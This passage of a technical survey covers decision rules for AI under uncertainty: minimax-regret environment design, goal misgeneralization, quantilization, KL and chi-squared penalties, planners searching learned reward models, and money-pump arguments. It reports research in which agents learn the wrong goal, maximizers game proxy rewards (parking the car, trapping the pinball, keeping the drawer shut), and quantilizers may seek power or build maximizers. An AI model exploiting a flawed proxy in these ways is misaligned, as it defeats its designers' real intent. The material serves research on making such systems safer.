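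| What the simulator draws uniformly | Share of slippery floors | Average, fast | Average, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 11% | **8.3** | 6 |
| Stopping distance | 56% | 1.7 | **6** |

Both simulators contain the same floors, but the trained robots will drive differently. This is the split-states problem in continuous form, since the second programmer has in effect listed the slippery floors more often. Maximin and minimax regret each lead to the same choice with either simulator.

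The maze experiments contain a more extreme case. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of building a maze. In the one they kept, the adversary chooses a tile for the start, a tile for the goal and then tiles for walls. In the other, it goes through all 169 tiles in order and puts the start, the goal, a wall or nothing on each one. Placing the start or the goal again moves it. If the choices are random, the start and the goal are both in the last row in under 1 per cent of mazes built the first way and about 95 per cent of those built the second way.

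PAIRED performed much worse with the second version, where solved routes were about 2 steps long instead of 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary, which still chooses at random, builds too many impossible mazes for any agent to learn from. So an algorithm that searches for high regret can depend heavily on how designers describe the levels, even though the minimax-regret rule does not.

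### When regret cannot fall any further

The success theorem assumes that one policy can succeed on every solvable level. That assumption fails when two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of the left or right arm, and the agent can't see which. Finding the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both versions of the maze, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

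Suppose the training set also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. The largest possible regret in an ordinary maze is 0.9, which is less than the 1 possible in a T-maze. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. A policy that tosses a coin in T-mazes has the same maximum regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. Minimax regret ranks these two policies as equal, which violates strong dominance, and in practice which one training produces is a matter of chance.

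Beukman and colleagues repair this by repeating the procedure:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and note which levels the adversary chose.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Find the smallest maximum regret on the remaining levels, changing the policy only in other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

They prove that the final policy still has the smallest possible maximum regret overall, and that no round increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. The procedure doesn't always find the lowest regret on those levels, because the agent has to follow the behaviour already fixed for T-mazes whenever a level looks like one at first.

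The ReMiDi algorithm did much better than standard regret training in tests with this kind of unavoidable regret. In one game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, for a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. The agent can see which lever is correct on some levels but has to guess on the others, where the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst mistake on a visible level has a regret of 2. Standard training therefore concentrated almost entirely on the levels where the agent had to guess, and the agent failed when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent pulled the correct lever every time it could see it, and guessed as well as the standard agent on the other levels.

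Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to show the problem, and they say it has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that practical methods use rough estimates of regret, which happen to keep the adversary from settling on the levels with the highest true regret. Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex. Their algorithm also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, and the designers of a large simulator may be unable to work this out.

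### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is skilled in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works as well as "go to the cheese". After deployment, the cheese may be anywhere.

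Training for the highest average return does little to teach an agent the difference between going to the cheese and going to the corner. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. Always running to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce a policy that always runs to the corner.

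A regret-maximizing adversary would instead pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where this policy earns almost no return. The paper proves that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels in the simulator, however rare some of them were in the original training mix. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If it sees only part, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no policy can avoid.

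The experiments used three small grid worlds. The first was the mouse in the corner task, the second usually had the cheese on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels in the third mostly had few keys and many chests, so a mouse could learn to hoard keys for their own sake. The experiments varied the share of revealing levels, in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, from 10 per cent down to 0.001 per cent.

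Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 per cent of the levels were revealing. In the dish task, the threshold was about 1 per cent. In the corner task, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the levels were revealing, and some methods needed fewer. The best combination used exact regret and made small random edits to the levels with the highest regret. It was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested.

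In the dish task, domain randomization was less robust even after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. However, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps.

How far these results extend to larger systems depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulator can produce revealing levels. When the training mix contained none, the methods that only select or copy levels had nothing to amplify, and success depended on edits that could move the cheese. The second is that the reward is correct on those levels. A regret-maximizing adversary concentrates training on rare cases, where designers are most likely to have overlooked a flaw in the reward function. If the reward is wrong there, this kind of training teaches the mistake more thoroughly than random sampling would.

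### Estimated regret is not true regret

The researchers could compute exact regret in the mouse tasks because a path-finding algorithm can find the best return in a small maze. They also tested an estimate that doesn't need such an algorithm, which subtracts the current policy's average return on a level from the highest return any attempt has achieved there. In the key task, agents seldom achieved a high return by luck on the revealing levels, so the estimate understated the regret there. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than domain randomization.

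PAIRED's regret estimate can also be misleading, because the antagonist may beat the protagonist for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Jiang found that, in a car-racing simulator, PAIRED often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Later methods mostly generate random levels and keep those with high estimated regret.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared two common estimates of regret with how often an agent solved each of 2,500 levels in a simulated robot-navigation task. The first estimate compares the best return so far on a level with the return the agent predicts. The second averages how much better than predicted the agent does, ignoring the moments when it does worse. The first rose slightly with the success rate, and the second was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. In a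 version with several robots, methods that used these estimates did no better than domain randomization.

The estimates were at fault, not the rule. When Rutherford and colleagues trained agents only on solvable levels and scored each level by its failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task, the agents did well. The score worked poorly once unsolvable levels were allowed, because a failure rate of 100 per cent then does not measure how much the agent could improve.

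Their own method gives up on regret and scores a level by its learnability,

p × (1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time. It is 0 for levels the agent always solves or never solves, so unsolvable levels drop out automatically. The researchers tested each agent on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 random solvable ones, and this method beat the regret-based ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the same score.

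Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to regret, which they estimate from drops in the agent's expected return during a level. In a predictable environment with accurate value estimates, such a drop is a lower bound on regret, because a better policy could have secured at least the return expected before the drop. This method identifies hard levels, such as mazes where the agent must fetch a key first, better than older estimates. But if the agent overestimates its return, an unsolvable level can also get a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

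That fix, like the learnability score, can give a score of 0 to the levels that matter most for goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so its success rate on those levels is 0 and both scores are 0, although its true regret is close to the maximum. To catch this mistake, a training method must distinguish solvable levels the agent has never solved from unsolvable ones, as the path-finding algorithm did in the mouse experiments.

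## Quantilization: maximin over hidden costs

Regret-based training concentrates on rare situations, which backfires if the reward is wrong there. Quantilization suits designers who expect their proxy reward to be wrong somewhere but can't say where. They need a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution, such as the actions people would take in the same job. Quantilization limits how far the system can depart from this distribution.

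Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers in 2015. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A human trader would rarely cause a crash, so a system that stays close to what traders do would rarely cause one either.

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, and picks at random from that part. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses a with probability

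Q(a) = D(a)/q

if a ranks above the cut-off and 0 if it ranks below. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. With q at 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it settles on the best action that the base distribution ever takes. A simple approximation for q = 0.1 is to draw 100 actions from the base distribution, rank them, and pick one of the top ten at random.

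### The limit on hidden cost

Suppose each action has a proxy value U(a) and a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative, so that its true value is U(a) − c(a). The designers don't know the costs, but they believe that the average cost under the base distribution is at most k. A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Therefore

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a) ≤ k/q.

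A 0.1-quantilizer thus has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know which actions are costly.

Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better trade-off. Take any policy S and find the action for which the ratio S(a)/D(a) is largest. Call this ratio t. If that action carries all the hidden cost, its cost can be as high as k/D(a), and the policy's expected cost is then t × k. No other arrangement of costs does more damage, because S(a) is at most t × D(a) for every action. The guaranteed value of S is therefore exactly

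(average proxy value of S) − t × k.

For a given t, the policy with the highest average proxy value assigns probability t × D(a) to the action with the highest proxy value, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the total probability reaches 1. That policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

So the maximin policy over all the allowed cost functions is always a quantilizer, and q is whatever makes the guarantee largest. Taylor restated the method as this kind of worst-case problem in January 2016. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls it a robust reward problem and writes it as

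max over S of min over I of E_S[ U(a) + I(a) ],

where I is a hidden reward whose average under human demonstrations is at least −k. Carey justifies this condition by arguing that a good teacher who leaves something out of the written reward will still show it in the demonstrations. The formula is Wald's rule, with policies as rows and hidden rewards as columns, although neither Taylor nor Carey calls it that.

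### An example with ten actions

Suppose ten actions are equally likely under the base distribution. Their proxy values are 1 to 10, and their average hidden cost is at most 0.4.

| q | Average proxy value | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.33 | **7.67** |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

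The best quantilizer picks one of the top three actions at random. The designers can find it by adding actions in descending order of proxy value, as long as the next action's value is higher than the current guarantee. The third action has a proxy value of 8, so adding it raises the guarantee from 7.5 to 7.67. The fourth has a value of only 7, so adding it would lower the guarantee. If the average hidden cost is below 0.1, the top action alone is best, and if it is above 4.5, the designers should copy the base distribution.

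The same example shows why choosing q by experiment is dangerous. As q falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the average proxy value, which the designers can see, rises from 9 to 10, while the guarantee falls from 7.67 to 6. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Weights on actions are not weights on states

A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution does not apply Laplace's rule, even though it treats actions as equally likely. Laplace's rule assigns equal probabilities to states of nature, which here are the possible cost functions, and the quantilizer assigns no probabilities to those. Listing the same cost function twice can therefore change the choice under Laplace's rule but not the quantilizer's.

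If the designers thought every action equally likely to be the costly one, each action would have an expected hidden cost of at most 0.4. The top action would be worth at least 9.6 on average, compared with 8.6 for the 0.3-quantilizer, so the designers would have no reason to randomize. They would have no reason to randomize under any other single set of probabilities either, because at least one action would be as good as the mixture.

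Hurwicz's rule also leads to a quantilizer here, but a less conservative one. In the best case there are no hidden costs, so a pessimism weight of one half has the same effect as halving k to 0.2, and the best q falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

Minimax regret takes the top action half the time and each of the next two a quarter of the time, so the resulting policy is not a quantilizer. It favors the top action because the best available value drops from 10 to 9 if that action carries the whole cost. Regret is therefore lower than if another action carried the cost and were chosen with the same probability. The policy's largest expected regret is 1.75, compared with 2.33 for the 0.3-quantilizer, but its guaranteed value is only 7.25.

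### Which axioms quantilizers break

The best quantilizer is a maximin policy, so it can change when every policy receives the same bonus in one state. Finding the worst case in the example requires considering only ten states, in each of which a different action carries a cost of 4. Suppose every policy also receives a bonus of 4 in the state where the top action is the costly one. The top action is then worth 10 in every state, so the maximin policy is to always take it.

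The quantilizer's advantage under maximin comes mainly from the rule's preference for mixing. No single action can guarantee more than 6, but a random choice among three guarantees 7.67. As with other random policies, this protection depends on the state being fixed before the draw. If the cost always fell on whichever action the quantilizer drew, the 0.3-quantilizer would get 9 − 4 = 5 on average, and taking the top action would be better.

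A rule can give up known proxy value without violating dominance. The 0.3-quantilizer gets an average proxy value of 9 when 10 is available, but the top action is not better in every state, because it may be the one with the hidden cost.

Adding options causes more trouble. Suppose the designers add ten copies of the worst action and keep the base distribution uniform. The top 30 per cent now contains six actions instead of three, so the average proxy value of a 0.3-quantilizer falls from 9 to 7.5, even though it never chooses any of the copies. Re-optimizing q helps only a little. The best value is now 0.2, which guarantees 6.5, down from 7.67 before the copies were added.

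Adding options doesn't normally affect maximin's ranking, but here it also changes the states, because each original action now has a probability of only 5 per cent and can hide a cost of 8 without pushing the average above 0.4. Nothing changes if the eleven versions of the worst action share its original 10 per cent. That is the sensible way to treat copies if the base distribution describes what people do, since listing an action eleven times doesn't make people do it eleven times as often.

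### When actions can be better than they look

The proof of the cost limit assumes that hidden rewards are never positive. If actions can also be better than their proxy value, large hidden gains on actions the quantilizer never takes can offset large hidden losses on actions it does take when averaged under the base distribution. Carey works out what happens under different limits on hidden gains and losses. In the ten-action example, with the same k, the results are as follows.

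| Hidden gains per action | Hidden losses per action | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.3-quantilizer | 7.67 |
| Up to 1 | No limit | 0.5-quantilizer | 6.2 |
| No limit | Up to 3 | Top action | 7 |
| No limit | Up to 6 | Copy the base distribution | 5.1 |
| No limit | No limit | Copy the base distribution | 5.1 |

If gains are unlimited but losses are at most 6, the 0.3-quantilizer, a compromise between taking the top action and copying, guarantees only 9 − 6 = 3. This is less than either the top action (4) or copying (5.1) guarantees. If losses are also unlimited, any departure from the base distribution could be arbitrarily bad.

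Ruling out hidden gains is more realistic for some tasks than for others. A video game designer may know that a trick can only make a high score less valuable. But ordinary human actions can have large unforeseen benefits or harms. Suppose half of them do 100 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 100 units of harm. People then break even on average, but counting only the harm gives an average hidden cost of 50. A 0.1-quantilizer could pick only harmful actions, and its cost limit of 500, ten times that average, is too weak to be useful.

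### Costs that build up over many choices

A system that quantilizes each of its decisions separately can drift far from the base distribution. With q at 0.3, ten such decisions can make a particular sequence of actions about 169,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If that sequence is harmful, its expected cost grows by the same factor. Quantilizing the whole plan once would limit the factor to about 3.3.

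In one of Taylor's examples, a system names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and earns that amount. Quantilizing each round separately with q = 0.125 makes both numbers at least 0.875. Quantilizing the pair with the same q allows any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95. If all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875, quantilizing each round multiplies the expected cost by 64, while quantilizing the pair multiplies it by 8.

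Round-by-round quantilizing keeps the original limit if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a version of this assumption, replacing the hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function. The best policy then needs no memory and can be computed in polynomial time. Carey instead treats each whole policy as a single action, which allows costs to depend on combinations of steps.

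Taylor's stock-trading example shows how the additive assumption can fail. A system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the result as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if costs were additive, the system would be at most twice as costly as coin tossing. But the trades together could form a dangerous program that a million coin tosses would almost certainly never produce.

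### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee covers only actions that have a nonzero probability under the base distribution. An action with a base probability of 0 can have an unlimited cost without affecting the average, so a policy that ever takes it has no guarantee. Carey points out that this rules out some methods that combine imitation with optimization. When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a robot's joint, any exact action has a base probability of 0. An algorithm that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to demonstrations can therefore incur an unlimited cost.

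*Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get a trusted distribution and how they would estimate its expected error. They could use human behaviour, but people may behave well only in familiar situations, and a distribution learned from records of their behaviour may include actions they would never take. A uniform distribution over all of a machine's possible actions is easier to specify, but designers would have no reason to expect its average cost to be low, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power (2022)* includes quantilizers among the decision-makers that tend to seek power.

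The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer delegates its task to a more dangerous system. Building a maximizer can be a good way to get a high proxy reward, but MIRI notes that a quantilizer will seldom build one if doing so is rare under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the quantilization procedure when it improves itself or builds a new agent. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

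Carey nevertheless tested an approximate version, which imitates only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. The three tasks came with proxies that reward the wrong thing:

- A car between two hills earns reward for being far to the right, although its real task is to finish quickly.
- A one-legged robot earns reward for leaning forward, although its real task is to keep moving without falling.
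- A pinball player earns the game's score, although the designer does not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers.

The data were 901 recorded runs for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot fall over and trapped the pinball. But plain imitation also avoided these failures. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the robot task did much better than imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. In theory, quantilizers should have had the best chance in pinball, where the hidden reward can only be negative. The experiments therefore give clearer support for staying close to demonstrations than for quantilizing them.

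### KL and chi-squared penalties

Most developers who want a system to stay near trusted behaviour don't use a cut-off. They usually subtract a KL penalty, as in language-model training, so the policy maximizes

(average proxy value) − λ × (KL divergence from the base distribution),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by e^(U(a)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

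Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that this is also a maximin problem. An imaginary adversary may subtract any cost C(a) from the reward for action a, but it pays a price of

Σ D(a) e^(C(a)/λ).

The adversary has no fixed budget, as it does in quantilization, but large costs quickly become too expensive. At the solution, the adversary's costs make all actions equally good. In the ten-action example, it charges exactly 1 more for the action worth 10 than for the one worth 9, so the agent cannot gain by shifting probability between them. (The entropic formula for uncertain rewards comes from a similar game.)

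A different assumption leads to a chi-squared penalty. Let w(a) be the ratio of the policy's probability for an action to the base probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ D(a) (w(a) − 1)².

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that if the proxy's errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ under the base distribution, a policy loses at most σ × √χ² because of them. The loss is the average of (w(a) − 1) times the error, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most the product of their standard deviations. The loss is largest when the proxy overrates each action in proportion to w(a) − 1, the relative increase in that action's probability under the policy.

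The best policy against such errors gives each action a probability proportional to its base probability times the amount by which its proxy value exceeds a threshold. With σ at 1, the top three actions in the example get probabilities of about 50, 33 and 17 per cent. This policy guarantees 7.63, compared with at most 7.59 for any quantilizer under this assumption. The table compares the three kinds of protection, including how much each deducts for always taking an action whose base probability is one in a million.

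| Limit on the adversary | Worst-case deduction | Best policy | Deduction for the rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most k | k × largest probability ratio | Quantilizer | 1,000,000 × k |
| Standard deviation at most σ | σ × √χ² | Probability rises with the excess over a threshold | About 1,000 × σ |
| Exponential price for costs | λ × KL divergence | Probability rises exponentially with proxy value | About 14 × λ |

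The KL penalty therefore offers little protection against rare actions with enormous hidden costs. In the ten-action example with an average hidden cost of at most 0.4, even the best choice of λ guarantees only 7.01, while the quantilizer guarantees 7.67. Bakshi and Bose note that a limit based on the square root of the KL divergence would hold if very large errors were sufficiently rare, but that heavy-tailed errors violate this condition.

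### A proxy that is only correlated with the true reward

Liu and colleagues' maximin method for correlated proxies, introduced in the section on minimax regret, uses a refined chi-squared penalty. To see where this penalty comes from, let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and standardize both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown remainder uncorrelated with the proxy.

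If g is the new policy's average proxy reward on this scale, its guaranteed gain over the reference policy is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² removes the part of the policy's departure that follows the proxy. The adversary can exploit only the rest, because that is all it controls.

In the ten-action example, the 0.3-quantilizer has g = 1.22 and χ² = 2.33. It guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above about 0.6. A gentler policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to (proxy value − 1), has χ² = g². It guarantees a gain for any positive correlation, but when the correlation is high, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the quantilizer's.

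The table compares this method with ORPO, the earlier method in Liu and colleagues' tests. ORPO subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −19,600 | **−268** | **16.9** | 12.7 |
| Pandemic policy | −5,310,000 | **−63** | −1.0 | **1.3** |
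| Blood glucose | −27.5 | **−1.7** | 6,000 | **6,300** |
| Tomato watering | −1.51 | **−1.37** | **6.3** | 4.6 |
| Language model | −1.84 | **−0.10** | **8.3** | 5.4 |

Maximin earned less true reward than ORPO in three of the five environments. It did better in the worst case, which leaves out situations that the reference policy never visited, but part of that advantage came from more thorough training of the network that measures χ². With the same extra training, ORPO's worst case improved to −13,500 in the traffic task, and in the tomato task it became −1.09, better than maximin's.

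However, all the worst cases are below 0. Copying the reference policy would guarantee 0, so an exact maximin policy could not have a worst case below 0. The training therefore found policies that are much less exposed to a bad reward function, but not the maximin policies the theory describes. The method also needs a value for r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

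### Planners that exploit learned rewards

Bakshi and Bose measured what happens when a robot searches for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. At each step, their planner takes a plan from a policy that copies demonstrations, makes 256 noisy versions of it, and scores each one. It then averages the versions, giving more weight to higher-scoring ones, and carries out the first action of the average. Lowering a temperature setting makes the weights favour the top scores more strongly, so the planner optimises the score more aggressively.

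The table shows average true returns in five settings. In the drawer and plate tasks, a robot arm has to open a drawer or slide a plate. The copied policy acts without search, and the perfect scorer uses the true reward.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
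| Hard search, perfect scorer | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated chi-squared rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With human labels, hard search lowered the drawer return by 76 per cent compared with the copied policy. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the copied policy opened it in all 10 of its own. Yet the scorer trained on these labels agreed with 97 per cent of the human comparisons that Bakshi and Bose held back for testing, the best result of any scorer they trained. The labeller could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner needed the correct order of close pairs like these.

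Accuracy on the labelled data generally gave little warning of failure. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. In quantilization terms, the average error has to be small under the distribution the system samples from, and high accuracy on another dataset doesn't establish that.

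Bakshi and Bose then prove how hard the planner should search if the scorer's errors across the candidate plans have a standard deviation of at most σ. The maximin policy uses the chi-squared weights, with a temperature λ that satisfies λ × √χ² = σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all candidates equally.

In a check on 2,042 individual states, using the true size of the errors, this rule never did worse than equal weights. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

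The true size of a deployed robot's errors is unknown, so the calibrated rule in the table estimates it from 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, ranked by true return. The rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. But its return was only 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's with synthetic labels, and with human labels it did not search at all. It beat the copied policy only on Hopper. As in Carey's experiments, most of the protection came from staying close to the demonstrations, and the search added little.

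The calibration also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the rankings came from the person whose labels had trained the scorer, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in every run. Correcting for the many pairs that the first person called ties also restored success in all 10 runs.

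Picking the best of N candidates is a common and simpler form of search. It makes no action more than N times as likely as the base distribution does, so if hidden costs are non-negative, their expected value has the same upper bound as under a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In Bakshi and Bose's tests with 500 labels, picking the best of 16 noisy actions instead of taking just one lowered the drawer return from 755 to 530 and the plate return from 878 to 375. With 2,000 labels, selection helped at every N they tried.

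Better labels also helped more than any change to the search rule. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget to compare the planner's own runs. Hard search then earned 834 on the drawer task instead of 504. When they also penalized disagreement among five scorers, it earned 975 and beat the copied policy.

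## What broken axioms cost an agent that acts over time

Bakshi and Bose's robot planner recalculates at every step, so it makes a long series of choices, each of which affects what it can choose next. Philosophers and economists have used such series to argue that breaking the axioms harms an agent, because it will pay for something it could have kept for free and will pay to avoid information.

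### A circle of regrets

Minimax regret can go round in a circle when an agent compares options two at a time.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Option a is at most 2 worse than b, in state 2, while b is 3 worse than a in state 1, so the agent prefers a to b. By the same margins, it prefers b to c and c to a.

Suppose the agent holds a, and a trader offers to swap it for c for a fee of 0.4. Accepting has a largest regret of 2.4 and refusing has one of 2.6, so the agent accepts. The regrets are the same for swapping c for b and then b for a, so it pays 0.4 each time. It then holds a again and is 1.2 poorer. Past fees lower all its later payoffs equally, so they don't affect its choices, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The same happens with any fee below 0.5. An agent that may randomize accepts each offer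 with probability 0.52, so it still loses money, but more slowly.

Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and Laplace's rule can't produce such a circle, because each gives an option a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives. The circle also disappears under minimax regret if the agent considers all three options together. Each option then has a maximum regret of 3, so the agent has no reason to pay for a swap.

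### Money pumps and foresight

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes a professor with circular preferences among three job contracts. The dean collects $20 for each swap, until the professor has the original contract back and $60 less. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences themselves are irrational. The argument works only if the professor knows the whole series of offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more.

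An agent with that knowledge can look ahead. Suppose the trader will make the same three offers but charge only for the last. The agent can predict that it would accept the last offer, so swapping c for b would leave it with a minus the fee. It prefers c to that, so it makes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

However, Gustafsson shows that a different order of offers defeats foresight. The trader first asks for 0.4 to let the agent keep a and leave. If the agent refuses, the trader offers b in exchange for a at no charge, and if it refuses again, c at no charge. The agent reasons backward:

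1. At the last offer, it would take c over a.
2. At the second offer, the real choice is therefore between b and c, and it would take b.
3. At the first offer, the real choice is between b and a minus 0.4. Their largest regrets are 2.6 and 2.4, so it pays.

It could have kept a for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Maximin does not produce cyclic preferences, but Gustafsson also constructs a money pump for agents that make the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, as a maximin agent does. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose a coin toss decides which ticket the agent gets. Heads gives a ticket that pays $100 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and tails gives one that pays $100 if it is black. Before the toss, the chance of winning is one half, whatever the mix of black and yellow.

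After heads, the ticket has a worst-case value of $33, so the agent would pay $30 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which is worth $67. After tails, the ticket has a worst-case value of $0, so the agent would pay $30 to exchange it for "red", which is worth $33. The agent therefore pays $30 however the coin lands, but its overall chance of winning is still one half. If it foresees this, it will pay $29 in advance to avoid the offers.

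### Choosing the whole policy at once

Both pumps fail against an agent that picks one plan for the entire series of offers and carries it out, because neither maximin nor minimax regret ever chooses a plan that matches another available plan but costs more. Paying 0.4 to keep option a has 0.4 more regret in every state than keeping it for free, so minimax regret never selects it. In the urn example, keeping the original tickets guarantees an average of $50, compared with $20 for exchanging them and $21 for paying to avoid the offers, so maximin keeps them.

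Gustafsson considers six versions of this reply and rejects them all. When the last offer arrives, the agent prefers c to a, and whatever reason it had for adopting its plan no longer applies. Sticking to the plan is then like honouring a sunk cost. If the agent instead makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option that the original problem did not contain, and a trader could charge for that option.

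These objections are stronger for people than for programs. A program that never recalculates its policy has this option built in, so its designers don't need to buy it from the trader. But a fixed policy can't respond sensibly to an offer that nobody foresaw.

### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

Writers on AI safety have used arguments like these to predict that capable agents will maximize expected utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, for example, presents a large family of "coherence theorems" as the reasoning behind expected utility. These theorems supposedly show that an agent risks following a strongly dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists.

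Gustafsson's own premises support Thornley on this point. The money-pump arguments rest on the premise that what is rational at any moment depends only on what the agent can still reach, and an agent with a fixed plan denies this. For continuity, the last axiom of expected utility theory, Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument, in which the agent pays a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of a benefit.

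Minimax regret over whole plans is a counterexample to the supposed theorem. It never selects a plan that is identical to another except that it costs more, yet no fixed utilities and probabilities could explain its choices from the three pairs of options above.

Within a single problem, though, such an agent can look like an expected-utility maximizer. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park use a standard result from game theory. When the problem has an equilibrium between the chooser and an imaginary adversary, a maximin or minimax-regret policy also has the highest average payoff under some "least favourable" prior. With a, b and c all available, this prior gives each state a probability of one third, and every option averages 3. Removing c changes the agent's apparent beliefs about the world, because the prior then gives state 1 a probability of 0.4, state 2 a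 probability of 0.6 and state 3 none.

Thornley's argument doesn't help an agent that compares options in pairs. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes that the agent can rank any two options, which a critic may reject, but the argument against cyclic preferences doesn't need that assumption.

### Paying not to know

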